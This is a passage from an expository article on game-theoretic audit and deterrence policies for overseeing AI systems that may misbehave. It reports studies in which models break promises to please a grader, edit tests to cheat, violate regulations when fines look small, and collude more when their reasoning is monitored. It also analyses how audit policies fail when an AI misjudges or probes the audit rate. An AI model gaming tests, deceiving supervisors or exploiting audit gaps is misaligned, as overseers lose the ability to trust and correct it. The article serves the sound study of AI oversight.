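A larger c lowers the threshold, so heavy punishment looks like a cheap substitute for auditing. The economist Gary Becker put the underlying idea in formal terms in 1968, treating an offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. In the audit game of Blocki and colleagues, the defender sets a punishment level x between 0 and 1 along with the audit probabilities. Attacking target i is then worth

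pᵢ(Uₐ − x) + (1 − pᵢ)Uᵤ

to the adversary, where Uₐ is its utility from attacking that target when the defender audits it, before punishment, and Uᵤ its utility when the defender does not. The defender can add a dummy target worth 0 to represent the choice not to violate. Comparing the formula with 0 gives the deterrence condition again, with g = Uᵤ and c = x − Uₐ. If Uᵤ is 0.5 and Uₐ is 0, for example, a punishment of 0.5 deters at an audit probability of 1/2, and the maximum punishment of 1 deters at 1/3.

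A punishment level of x lowers the defender's utility by ax whether or not anyone offends, so the maximum is not always the defender's best choice. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons for this loss in a workplace: harsh penalties create a climate of fear, and an employer who may have to suspend people must keep spare staff. The paper's model also allows several auditors with different remits, such as managers who can review only their own subordinates.

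The punishment level, x, makes the best policy harder to compute. For any fixed x the problem is a linear program, but the defender's result can rise and fall several times as x increases, so a simple search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. The algorithm in the 2013 paper can get as close to the best policy as the defender wishes, in time polynomial in the number of targets.

Both papers take the adversary's utilities as inputs. The 2014 paper notes that such inputs "are never known with certainty" and concludes that high-precision arithmetic would be pointless. But rounding matters less than where the solution lies. A lemma in the 2013 paper shows that, apart from some edge cases, the best policy either never audits a target other than the adversary's favorite, or audits it just enough to leave the adversary exactly indifferent between that target and the favorite. Auditing such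 a target more would be wasted if the utilities are right, but if the defender has slightly underestimated what the adversary gains from it, the attack moves there.

### Why small errors cause jumps

Violations A and B are a small example of this. Suppose the AI gains 1 from either violation if it escapes and nothing if the overseer catches it. One audit a day can't deter the AI, but the overseer can still influence which violation it commits. If the overseer audits for A with probability p and for B otherwise, A escapes with probability 1 − p and B with probability p, so the AI prefers B whenever p is above 1/2. The overseer also prefers B, because it causes a loss of 3, compared with 6 for A.

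| Probability of auditing for A | Expected loss if the AI commits B | Expected loss if the AI commits A | The AI commits A if it values A more than B by over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 3 | 0% |
| 0.51 | 1.53 | 2.94 | 4% |
| 0.55 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 22% |
| 0.60 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The overseer's best commitment is p = 1/2, provided that the AI, which is then indifferent between A and B, chooses B. The expected loss is 1.5, compared with the minimax value of 2, but it is 3 if the AI chooses A. Raising p to 0.51 barely increases the loss from B and is enough to make an AI that values A and B equally prefer B, but an AI that values A 5 percent more than B will still choose A. Raising p further, up to 2/3, allows for larger errors in the estimate of the AI's utilities but gives up more of the improvement over minimax. At p = 2/3, the overseer is back at the minimax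 policy, and the expected loss is 2 whichever action the AI chooses.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this fragility is normal in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits and a follower responds. The usual solution assumes that a follower with several equally good responses picks the one the leader likes best. The leader's commitment is unstable if another of those responses would leave the leader worse off. If the follower's utilities are fixed at any values and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 there is a single best commitment, and it is either pure (the leader always takes the same action) or mixed and unstable. If the follower's utilities are drawn at random too, the best commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

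The reason is geometric. Each response the follower could make is best against some region of the leader's possible commitments. Within a region, the leader's expected payoff is linear in its probabilities, so the best point lies at a corner. A corner at which the leader randomizes also touches a neighboring region, where the follower would respond differently. There the follower is indifferent between the two responses, but they would give the leader the same payoff only by coincidence. Minimax policies don't have this problem in a zero-sum game, because responses that are equally good for the follower are always equally bad for the leader.

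"Almost all games" refers to randomly drawn payoffs, and a real loss table may contain repeated entries and zeros that a random draw would never produce. But the example with A and B has two zeros, and its best commitment is still unstable. The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the jump. Bulinski and colleagues show that a mixed commitment with a very small jump is unlikely when the leader's payoffs vary widely, but they caution that this doesn't make large jumps likely.

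Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved in 2010 that in almost all games, the leader can find a commitment close to the best one that earns nearly as much even if the follower breaks every tie against the leader. In the table, 0.51 is such a commitment. The result assumes that the leader knows the follower's utilities exactly and that the follower always picks its best response.

It also assumes that the follower knows the leader's probabilities. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower who watches the leader's past moves and takes the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. In one of their games, the leader's best commitment is to flip a fair coin, which gives the leader a payoff of 1/2 if the follower knows the exact probabilities. A follower who estimates them from past flips will think the coin is slightly biased, and the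 leader's average payoff drops to about 0. A longer record doesn't help, because about half of all estimates still err in the direction that is bad for the leader.

An AI that learned the overseer's habits from a log of past audits would behave the same way. At p = 1/2 in the table, it would choose A about half the time, for an average loss of about 2.25, which is worse than the minimax value the overseer gave up. Deterrence can also fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, audits always recognize the violation, and the overseer audits 11 percent of days. Over 50 days, an AI will see four or fewer audits about a third of the time. It would then estimate the audit rate at 8 percent or less and start violating, even though the overseer had judged its utilities correctly.

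Muthukumar and Sahai ran simulations on random games with five targets and found that the standard commitment performed badly on average. They recommend moving the commitment away from the border by an amount that shrinks as the follower's record gets longer. In a zero-sum game, no margin is needed because the follower's best response is already the worst one for the leader, so a follower who misreads the record can only help the leader.

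### When the auditor responds to incentives too

In the models so far, the overseer fixes an audit rate and keeps to it. An auditor that is itself a trained model may not keep to a fixed rate, since auditing takes effort and finds nothing when everyone behaves. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* treats the auditor as a second player. The solver, the model that does the work, receives a reward r_A if an audit clears its answer or no audit takes place, and a lower reward r_M if an audit finds misalignment. It also gains a private benefit Ω from misaligned answers, which it keeps even if caught. The auditor receives r_catch for a correct catch, loses r_fp for a false alarm, and loses r_audit for every audit.

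The solver is indifferent when the chance of an audit times r_A − r_M equals Ω. In equilibrium the auditor therefore audits with probability

Ω/(r_A − r_M).

This is the deterrence threshold in other symbols, with the private gain in the numerator and r_A − r_M in the place of g + c. If Ω is twice what the designer assumed, deterrence takes twice as many audits, and if Ω exceeds r_A − r_M, no audit rate is enough. The solver's answers, for their part, are aligned with probability

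(r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

This formula contains nothing about the solver. Suppose Ω is 1, r_A − r_M is 10, and the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 1 on each audit, and loses nothing extra on false alarms. The auditor then checks 10 percent of answers, and 90 percent of answers are aligned. If the designer doubles r_A − r_M, the auditor checks only 5 percent, and the aligned share stays at 90 percent. The share of answers that are misaligned and escape audit rises slightly, from 9 percent to 9.5 percent. The aligned share doesn't improve because, if the solver misbehaved less than one time in ten, the auditor would lose more from audits than it gained and would stop, leaving the solver no reason to behave. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew the same conclusion about human offenders in *Penalty has no impact on crime* (1990). The result doesn't apply to an overseer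 who can commit to an audit rate, because that rate doesn't fall when the penalty rises.

Errors by the judges who resolve an audit make deterrence more expensive. An appendix to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* considers judges who condemn a misaligned answer with probability t and an aligned one with probability f, and a solver that by accident does the opposite of what it set out to do with probability ε. The required audit rate is then

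Ω/((1 − 2ε)(t − f)(r_A − r_M)).

With t = 0.8, f = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the 10 percent in the example becomes about 21 percent. False accusations weaken deterrence as much as missed violations do, because a solver that expects punishment either way gains less by behaving.

Two learning systems will not necessarily settle at this equilibrium. As the solver becomes reliable, the auditor has less reason to check, which in turn gives the solver less reason to be reliable. The paper points out that training is not guaranteed to return to the balance between them. It proposes a controller that periodically picks one of eight reward schedules, favoring those that have recently produced good results on problems held back from training.

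The experiment used two copies of the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose any bug in the program or declined. With the adaptive rewards, the share of all responses that were wrong programs fell from 0.619 to 0.286. The final share was 0.608 and 0.598 under two fixed reward schedules, and 0.622 when the solver trained alone. On LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the share was 0.5675 with the adaptive rewards, compared with 0.8400 under one of the fixed schedules. The adaptive solver improved partly by declining more often, and it completed fewer of the benchmark's tasks correctly than the solver trained with that fixed schedule. Each method had a single training run.

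The result is evidence that the choice of rewards changes how often a model submits bad work. It is weaker evidence for the formulas, because nobody measured Ω. In the paper, "incentive" is shorthand for whatever training makes more likely, with no assumption that the model reasons about rewards. To set an audit rate using the deterrence condition, an overseer needs a number for the AI's gain, and there is no accepted way to obtain one.

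### What models learn to seek

The best current evidence on what reinforcement learning (training by scored trial and error) leads a model to pursue comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examine how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be the program that scores answers in training or a monitor that watches the model in use. This dependence is hard to determine by observation, because a model pursuing a good score acts the same as one pursuing what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

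The study therefore separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could not finish without a certain editing tool, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

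| Saved version of OpenAI's o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, and for harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and an invented EU law, while their choices among those other authorities changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its measured shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

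Deterrence looks feasible for a model like the late o3, since a changed belief about what earns a good score removed most of the broken promises. The finding is hard to apply to a new setting because some models may want the grader's approval for its own sake, while others may want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The study's definition doesn't distinguish the two kinds, and both would behave well under a credible audit. But a model of the second kind loses its reason to please the auditor once the auditor can no longer affect what it cares about. Then c falls to 0 and the required detection probability rises to 1. An overseer who had estimated c from the model's earlier conduct would have no warning of this change.

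Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one possible motivation for an AI, and that several related motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The overseer is therefore uncertain about what the AI would count as a gain, as well as how large that gain would be.

The measurements come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed more about the models than the beliefs they were meant to change. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another, so they attribute reward-seeking to a model on a given kind of task. The deterrence condition requires the ratio of g to c for the specific violation, and a difference between two rates of broken promises doesn't give that ratio.

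### Whether models weigh penalties at all

The word "utility" implies that an agent makes the same choice whenever the stakes are the same, however they are described, and that a higher penalty never makes a violation more attractive. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested both implications in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, using twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant's instructions told it to watch costs and included an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so a violation saved the company $2,400.

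When the instructions stated the requirement without mentioning a penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 percent for Gemma 4. Five models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, stayed at 100 percent.

A cost-benefit calculation can't easily explain this. An agent that weighed only money would have bought from the uncertified supplier when there was no penalty, and adding a fine could not have made that choice more attractive. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centers, in which parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. Alternatively, some models may have assumed a serious penalty until the instructions named a small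 one. In either case, an overseer who announced a low audit rate to such a model, confident that the rate was high enough to deter it, could cause the violations the overseer meant to prevent.

Large penalties didn't make every model comply either. In another version, the instructions called the rule optional but warned of a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, which outweighs the saving if the chance of a fine is above one in three. Gemini 3 Flash complied 18 percent of the time, while four other models always complied. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of training predicted how each model would respond.

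Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, varied the audit instead of the fine. They gave coding agents 20 small tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so an honest solution could not pass them all. An agent was counted as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the contradictory one. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of attempts, Qwen in 69 percent and DeepSeek in 65 percent. In half the attempts, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every file change. The effect of this warning was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agents may have thought they had nothing to lose, because the warning mentioned no consequence.

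When the instructions included a different sentence, saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, the agents cheated in none of the 280 attempts across seven models. The sentence changed neither the chance of detection nor any penalty. Much of the cheating therefore seems to have come from how the agents resolved conflicting instructions, which the deterrence condition doesn't represent.

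Asking the models about their preferences would not have helped. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in the written dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it beforehand. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) studied AI agents that could collude with each other in a market. Telling the agents that someone would monitor their behavior or reasoning generally reduced collusion only slightly, and in one condition an agent colluded significantly more after learning that its reasoning was being monitored.

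These experiments are evidence against treating g and c as fixed properties of today's models, but the deterrence model may fit later models better. The o3 results suggest that more reinforcement learning can make a model pursue the grader's approval more consistently. A more consistent model would be easier to describe with a utility function and closer to the exact best response that produces the jumps. A model that responds erratically sometimes violates on both sides of the threshold, so a small error in estimating its gain changes the expected loss less abruptly.

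An overseer could skip estimating the model's utilities and instead measure how often it violates at various announced audit rates. That would catch a model that reacts perversely to a small fine. It would be less informative about a rare violation with a much larger gain than any test can offer. The model might also disbelieve the announced rate because it suspects a test. Højmark and colleagues taught their models about the grader through training documents partly because a capable model may recognize a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

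## Audit policies that allow for a range of AI utilities

An overseer who can't measure what an AI gains from a violation may still be fairly sure that the gain lies within a certain range. The overseer can then look for an audit policy that works for every value in that range. Such a policy is called robust, and the range is its uncertainty set. Robust policies are less fragile than policies built on a single estimate, but they usually require more auditing, and their guarantees don't cover an AI whose utilities lie outside the range.

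The deterrence condition shows both effects. It requires the probability of catching a violation, pd, to be at least g/(g + c), where g is the AI's gain and c is its loss when caught. Suppose the overseer's best guess is g = 1 and c = 9, but g could be as high as 3 and c as low as 6. The AI that is hardest to deter has the largest gain and the smallest loss, so the overseer sets pd for g = 3 and c = 6. As before, the overseer loses 100 from an undetected violation and nothing from a detected one.

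| The AI's true utilities | Required pd | Expected loss at pd = 0.1 | Expected loss at pd = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, c = 9 (the best guess) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| g = 3, c = 6 (the edge of the range) | 1/3 | 90 | 0 |
| g = 6, c = 6 (outside the range) | 1/2 | 90 | 67 |

To cover the range, the overseer must catch violations more than three times as often as the best guess requires. If the best guess was right, the extra audits achieve nothing, but the overseer needs them to be robust to the rest of the range. The AI in the last row violates at every opportunity, so losses still jump suddenly, but further from the best guess.

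There are four main ways to replace the single estimate.

| Formulation | What the overseer supplies | What the policy guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over types | Several possible sets of utilities, with a probability for each | The lowest loss on average over those types |
| Intervals | A lowest and a highest value for each utility | A limit on expected loss for any utilities inside the intervals |
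| Minimax regret | The same intervals | A limit on how much the overseer loses by not knowing the utilities |
| Near-optimal responses | One estimate of the utilities and a margin δ | A limit on expected loss for any response within δ of the AI's best |

### Probabilities for different types of AI

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader assigns a probability to each type of follower it might face. It then commits to the policy with the best average result, assuming that each type does what is best for itself. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) describes DOBSS, a program that solves these games. Los Angeles International Airport had used it to schedule security since 2007.

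Suppose the types are the three AIs in the first table, and the overseer's audit cost is proportional to pd and equals 30 when detection is certain. The last two columns show the total expected cost under two priors, with each prior's probabilities listed in the order of the first table.

| pd | Cost of audits | Total if the prior is 90%, 8%, 2% | Total if the prior is 94%, 5%, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
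| 0.1 | 3 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| 1/2 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A pd of 1/3 is better under the first prior, and a pd of 0.1 is better under the second. The priors differ by only a few percentage points, and nobody can estimate the probability of a rare type of AI that precisely.

The average over AI types also means something different from the average in a minimax value. Over a hundred days of random audits, good and bad draws tend to balance out, but an AI's type doesn't change from day to day. An overseer with a pd of 1/3 whose AI is of the third type loses 67 on average every day. Using many copies of the model doesn't help, because they are presumably all of the same type.

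### Intervals and the set of possible attacks

In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) represent uncertain payoffs as ranges instead of probability distributions. They point out that security experts may know that terrorists find some targets more attractive than others, but can hardly put an exact value on an attack. Experts also find it easier to give a lowest and a highest value than a probability distribution.

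In their game, a defender has enough resources to cover m of n targets at a time and covers target i with probability xᵢ. The attacker learns these probabilities and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The defender knows only an interval for each of the attacker's payoffs, so the attacker's expected payoff from target i also has a range:

vmin(i) = xᵢ · (lowest payoff if covered) + (1 − xᵢ) · (lowest payoff if uncovered)

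vmax(i) = xᵢ · (highest payoff if covered) + (1 − xᵢ) · (highest payoff if uncovered).

Let R be the largest vmin(i) over all targets. Whatever its true payoffs are, the attacker can get at least R by attacking the target with this vmin, so it will never attack a target whose vmax is below R. It might attack any other target, because that target's payoff could be at the top of its interval while all the other payoffs are at the bottom of theirs. The potential attack set is therefore every target with vmax(i) ≥ R, and the defender chooses the coverage with the best worst case over this set.

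Suppose the audit targets are violations A and B, with losses of 6 and 3, and p is again the probability of auditing for A. The AI gains between 0.9 and 1.1 from either violation if it escapes detection, and nothing if caught. At p = 0.52, A is worth between 0.43 and 0.53 to the AI, and B between 0.47 and 0.57. R is 0.47, and A can be worth more than that, so the AI might choose A. The overseer's worst case is therefore 6 × 0.48 = 2.88. At p = 0.56, A is worth at most 0.484 and B at least 0.504, so A is outside the set. The worst case is then the loss from B, which is 3 × 0.56 = 1.68.

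The set changes with the coverage, so a single linear program can't find the best policy. Kiekintveld and colleagues instead guess a result, check whether any coverage achieves it, and adjust the guess. In the example, the check for an expected loss of 1.8 goes as follows.

1. Assume that B is the target that determines R, and give it just enough coverage to keep its own loss at 1.8. That is 0.4, because 3 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8. R is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.
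2. Find the cheaper way to deal with A. Keeping its loss to 1.8 would take coverage of 0.7. Removing it from the set takes only about 0.51, because 1.1 × (1 − 0.51) is just below 0.54. (A also needs enough coverage to keep its vmin from exceeding R, which 0.51 provides.)
3. Add up the coverage. The total is 0.91, and the overseer has one audit a day, so a loss of 1.8 is achievable.

If the total had been too high, the next step would have been to repeat the check with A as the target that determines R. A guess fails only if it fails with every target in that role. A loss of 1.6 fails because it requires a total of 1.03 when B determines R and 1.47 when A does. The answer therefore lies between 1.6 and 1.8, and repeatedly halving that interval gives 1.65. The number of steps grows with n² and with the logarithm of the required precision. The algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half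 the time that a standard exact method needed for 300.

Wider intervals push the policy toward minimax:

| AI's gain from an escaped violation | Probability of auditing for A | Violations the AI might choose | Guaranteed limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | just above 0.50 | B | 1.5 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | just above 0.55 | B | 1.65 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | just above 0.60 | B | 1.8 |
| 0.67 to 1.33 | 0.67 | A or B | 2 |
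| 0 to 2 | 0.67 | A or B | 2 |

In the fourth row, the overseer could still rule out A by raising p above 2/3, but the loss from B would then exceed 2. The overseer does better to accept that the AI might choose either violation and minimize the larger loss, which is the minimax problem. In the last row, R is 0, so both violations are in the set under every policy and the AI's utilities no longer matter. The same happens in any interval game once the intervals are wide enough.

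The guarantee is never worse than the minimax value, because the overseer can always choose the minimax policy, which limits the loss from every target. But an overseer who chooses a different policy gives up that limit if the AI's utilities fall outside the intervals. For example, at p = 0.56, an AI that gains 1.3 from A and 1 from B chooses A, and the expected loss is 2.64.

Intervals can also make an audit policy too cautious, because they allow each utility to vary independently. Suppose the overseer doesn't know how much the AI gains from an escaped violation but is certain that A and B are worth the same to it. Any p above 1/2 then makes the AI prefer B, so no extra margin is necessary. The interval method adds one anyway, because it allows for a high gain from A together with a low gain from B.

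Kiekintveld and colleagues tested the effect of widening the intervals on 200 random games. With wider intervals, the defender did slightly worse against an attacker with the payoffs originally assumed, and better against one that always hit the target worst for the defender. They also tested games with known probability distributions for the attacker's payoffs. A defender who used only the average of each payoff did badly in every test, and the interval method did about as well as the best method designed for distributions. But they got that result by trying several interval widths and keeping the most successful one. An overseer can't choose a width this way because it doesn't know the AI's true utilities.

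Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, acknowledge that planning for the worst values may seem paranoid, as if nature chose them out of spite. They define the opportunity cost of uncertainty as the extra payoff a player could get from being less uncertain if the other players' actions stayed the same. Their players are unsure of their own payoffs, but an overseer can measure the effect of its uncertainty about an AI in a similar way. In the table, narrowing the interval from 0.8–1.2 to 0.9–1.1 lowers the guaranteed loss by 0.15 a day, so research that achieved this would be worth up to that much.

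### Minimax regret

When the intervals are wide, the interval method ignores how much better the overseer could have done if the AI's utilities turned out to be favorable. Minimax regret takes this into account. A policy's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss the overseer could have achieved if it had known the utilities. The overseer computes each policy's largest regret over the intervals and picks the policy for which this maximum is smallest.

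If the AI's gain from an escaped violation could be anywhere from 1 to 4 for each of A and B, the interval method returns the minimax policy, p = 2/3.

| The AI's true gains | Lowest loss if the overseer knew them | Loss at p = 2/3 | Loss at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from A, 4 from B | 0.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 from A, 1 from B | 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 |

An AI with the utilities in the first row prefers B so strongly that the overseer could audit for B nearly 80 percent of the time without driving it to A. That would give a loss of 0.6, so the minimax policy has a regret of 1.4 in this row. At p = 0.6, the regret is 1.2 in both rows, which is the smallest maximum regret any policy can achieve.

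But the p = 0.6 policy allows an expected loss of 2.4, which exceeds the minimax ceiling of 2. Minimax regret is therefore a poor choice for an overseer who mainly wants to limit serious harm. It suits an overseer who will have to justify the audit policy once the AI's utility is known.

*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes an algorithm called ARROW that applies minimax regret to wildlife protection. Rangers know how many animals live in the areas they patrol but can only guess about the rest of a park. The game treats the rangers' loss as the poachers' gain, so the rangers are unsure of their own losses too. Payoffs can take any value within given intervals, which leaves infinitely many possibilities, so ARROW starts with a small sample. It finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret on that sample, searches the intervals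 for payoffs that would make that policy's regret larger, adds these to the sample and repeats. A version of the algorithm finds the exact answer if the poachers always choose their best target, but the search may overlook the payoffs with the greatest regret if they sometimes choose worse ones.

### Allowing any near-optimal response

The remaining formulation keeps a single estimate of the AI's utilities but assumes that the AI may choose any action that is nearly the best for it. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, define the near-optimal responses to a policy x as all actions j with

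u(x, j) > max over k of u(x, k) − δ,

where u is the follower's expected utility. The leader picks the policy whose worst result over these responses is best for the leader. The outcome is a robust Stackelberg equilibrium. Gan and colleagues prove that one exists in every game for any δ above 0.

This definition covers small errors in the estimated utilities. Suppose no entry in the overseer's table of AI utilities is wrong by more than e, and the AI's true favorite is action j. The errors can make j look worse by at most e and any other action look better by at most e, so j is at most 2e below the best action in the table, and any δ above 2e includes it. The same margin can cover an AI that slightly misjudges the audit probabilities or makes small mistakes, so the overseer doesn't need to know why the AI departs from the predicted response.

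The leader's payoff in a robust equilibrium lies between its payoff under the standard commitment and the maximin value, the payoff it can guarantee against every response. (When payoffs are written as losses, the maximin policy is the minimax policy.) How fast the payoff falls as δ grows depends on Δ, which Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap. For each of the follower's actions, the leader finds the policy that makes that action better for the follower than all the others by the widest margin, and Δ is the smallest of these margins. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and δ is less than Δ, the leader's payoff in the robust equilibrium is at most δ/Δ lower than under the standard commitment. The proof mixes the standard commitment with a share, δ/Δ, of the policy that most strongly favors the response the leader wants. Every other response is then worse for the follower by at least δ, and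 the leader loses at most its full payoff on that share.

If the AI gains 1 from an undetected violation of either kind, then auditing for A every day makes B better than A by 1, and auditing for B every day does the reverse, so Δ is 1. With δ = 0.1, the overseer audits for A with probability 0.55 and has an expected loss of 1.65, compared with 1.5 under the standard commitment. The margin therefore increases the expected loss by 0.15, much less than the theorem's upper bound of 0.6, which is a tenth of the payoff range.

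The theorem is least useful for an AI that loses little by being caught. If the AI loses nothing, no audit policy can make it strictly prefer to comply, so Δ is at most 0 and the theorem gives no bound.

Using a single δ can also require more auditing than necessary. If the AI's gains could be off by 0.1, the 2e rule gives δ = 0.2 and an audit probability of 0.6, while the interval method needs only a little over 0.55. The policy also limits losses only from actions within the margin, so there is no limit on the loss from an action just outside it. De Nittis and Trovò mention a more gradual method, called MATCH, which keeps the defender's loss from an attacker's deviation below a fixed multiple of what the attacker gives up by deviating.

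Robust equilibria are also hard to compute. Gan and colleagues prove that even finding a close approximation is NP-hard in general, so the computation time probably grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the game. The interval algorithm avoids this because in a security game the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether the defender covers it. An overseer can't safely substitute the standard commitment or the maximin policy, because Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both fall at least a quarter of the payoff range short of the robust policy. Later work on robust leaders considers groups of followers. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026), the leader assumes that the followers will settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the leader.

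### A test with human attackers

Pita and colleagues tested a policy of this type on people. In their game, three pirates guarded eight doors, and each player tried to steal the treasure behind one of them. All players could see the rewards and penalties for every door. Some also saw where the pirates had stood in 5 or 20 earlier rounds, some were told the exact probability that each door was guarded, and some were told nothing about the pirates' positions. Altogether, 218 engineering students played 2,960 games, with each point worth 15 cents.

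The standard policy came from DOBSS and assumed players would choose their best door. Pita and colleagues compared it with maximin and with COBRA, their own robust method, which allows for players choosing any door within 2.5 points of their best. A second version of COBRA also allows for anchoring, a tendency to assume all doors are equally well guarded until evidence suggests otherwise. The table gives results from one of the four sets of payoffs, for players who knew the exact probabilities.

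| Policy | Pirates' predicted payoff | Payoff if the player picks the pirates' worst door | Players whose choice was at least as good for the pirates as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.39 | −5 | 12.5% |
| COBRA | −0.36 | −4.58 | 70% |
| COBRA with anchoring | −0.30 | −5 | 95% |
| Maximin | −1.63 | −1.63 | 100% |

The standard policy had the best predicted payoff but did badly, averaging −2.19. COBRA with anchoring averaged −0.33, close to its prediction. Maximin guaranteed at least −1.63, so it also beat the standard policy, but it spread the guards over doors that hardly anyone chose.

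With another set of payoffs, in which deviations hurt the pirates less, the standard policy did significantly better than all the others, including the robust ones, when players knew the probabilities. Pita and colleagues later found an anchoring setting that did slightly better in that case, with an average of −1.35 against −1.5, but only after testing new values on new players. One of the four sets of payoffs was zero-sum, and for that set the standard policy, maximin and COBRA without anchoring were identical.

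The third column gives an overseer of AI reason for caution. COBRA with anchoring left one door as exposed as the standard policy did, and it succeeded because students rarely chose that door. The 2.5-point margin and the anchoring correction describe how people choose, and there is no reason to expect the same values to fit a language model. The screen also displayed the players' payoffs, so the experiment tested unpredictable responses to known incentives, whereas an overseer of AI has to guess the incentives too.

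### Delegating to an AI that may be aligned or misaligned

An overseer may be unable to give even a rough range for an AI's utilities. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers only the two extremes, an aligned AI with exactly the same utilities as its designer and a misaligned AI with the opposite utilities. The designer assigns no probability to either and instead compares the best case with the worst.

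In the main example, the AI decides which patients receive a risky treatment. The designer gains 1 for each treated patient who benefits, loses 1 for each who is harmed, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. The designer knows what share of patients would benefit, but not which ones. The designer can't check the AI's individual decisions but can count how many patients it treats, and so fixes that number in advance.

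Suppose 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment and the designer has the AI treat 4/9 of them. An aligned AI that can identify the right patients treats exactly those who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9 per patient in the population. A misaligned AI with the same information treats only patients who will be harmed, for a payoff of −4/9. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get 0, so delegation raises the payoff by 4/9 in the best case and lowers it by 4/9 in the worst.

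This equality holds for any share of patients who benefit. If the share is 7/10, the designer without an AI treats everyone, for a payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the designer has the AI treat 7/10 of patients, the best case is that it treats exactly those who benefit, for a payoff of 0.7. In the worst case, it treats the 3/10 who will be harmed and another 4/10 who benefit, for a payoff of 0.1. Delegating therefore raises the best case by 0.3 and lowers the worst case by 0.3. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's information is unrestricted, every gain in the best case brings a loss as large in the worst case. Limiting how many patients the AI may treat reduces both the gain and the loss, but doesn't make the loss smaller than the gain. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore not delegate.

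The exchange improves if the designer also restricts what the AI knows. In the group where 4/9 of patients would benefit, the designer could provide only data that can't be used to single out any set of patients in which fewer than 1/3 benefit. The AI may still be able to identify patients who are certain to benefit. The designer now has the AI treat 1/6 of patients. In the best case, all of them benefit and the payoff is 1/6. In the worst case, a third of them benefit and the payoff is 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 would score this arrangement at 5/8 × (−1/18) + 3/8 × 1/6 = 1/36, better than the 0 from not delegating.

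The right restriction depends on what the designer would do without the AI. If most patients would not benefit, the designer treats nobody by default and uses the AI to find exceptions. The AI should then have data that reveal who will clearly benefit, but limited data on who will clearly be harmed. If most patients would benefit, the advice is reversed. The designer should also delegate first in groups where about half of patients benefit. In one example, the share who benefit is 4/9 among patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 among those aged 40 to 75, and 1/10 among those over 75. As the designer becomes more cautious, it stops delegating for the oldest group first and the youngest group last.

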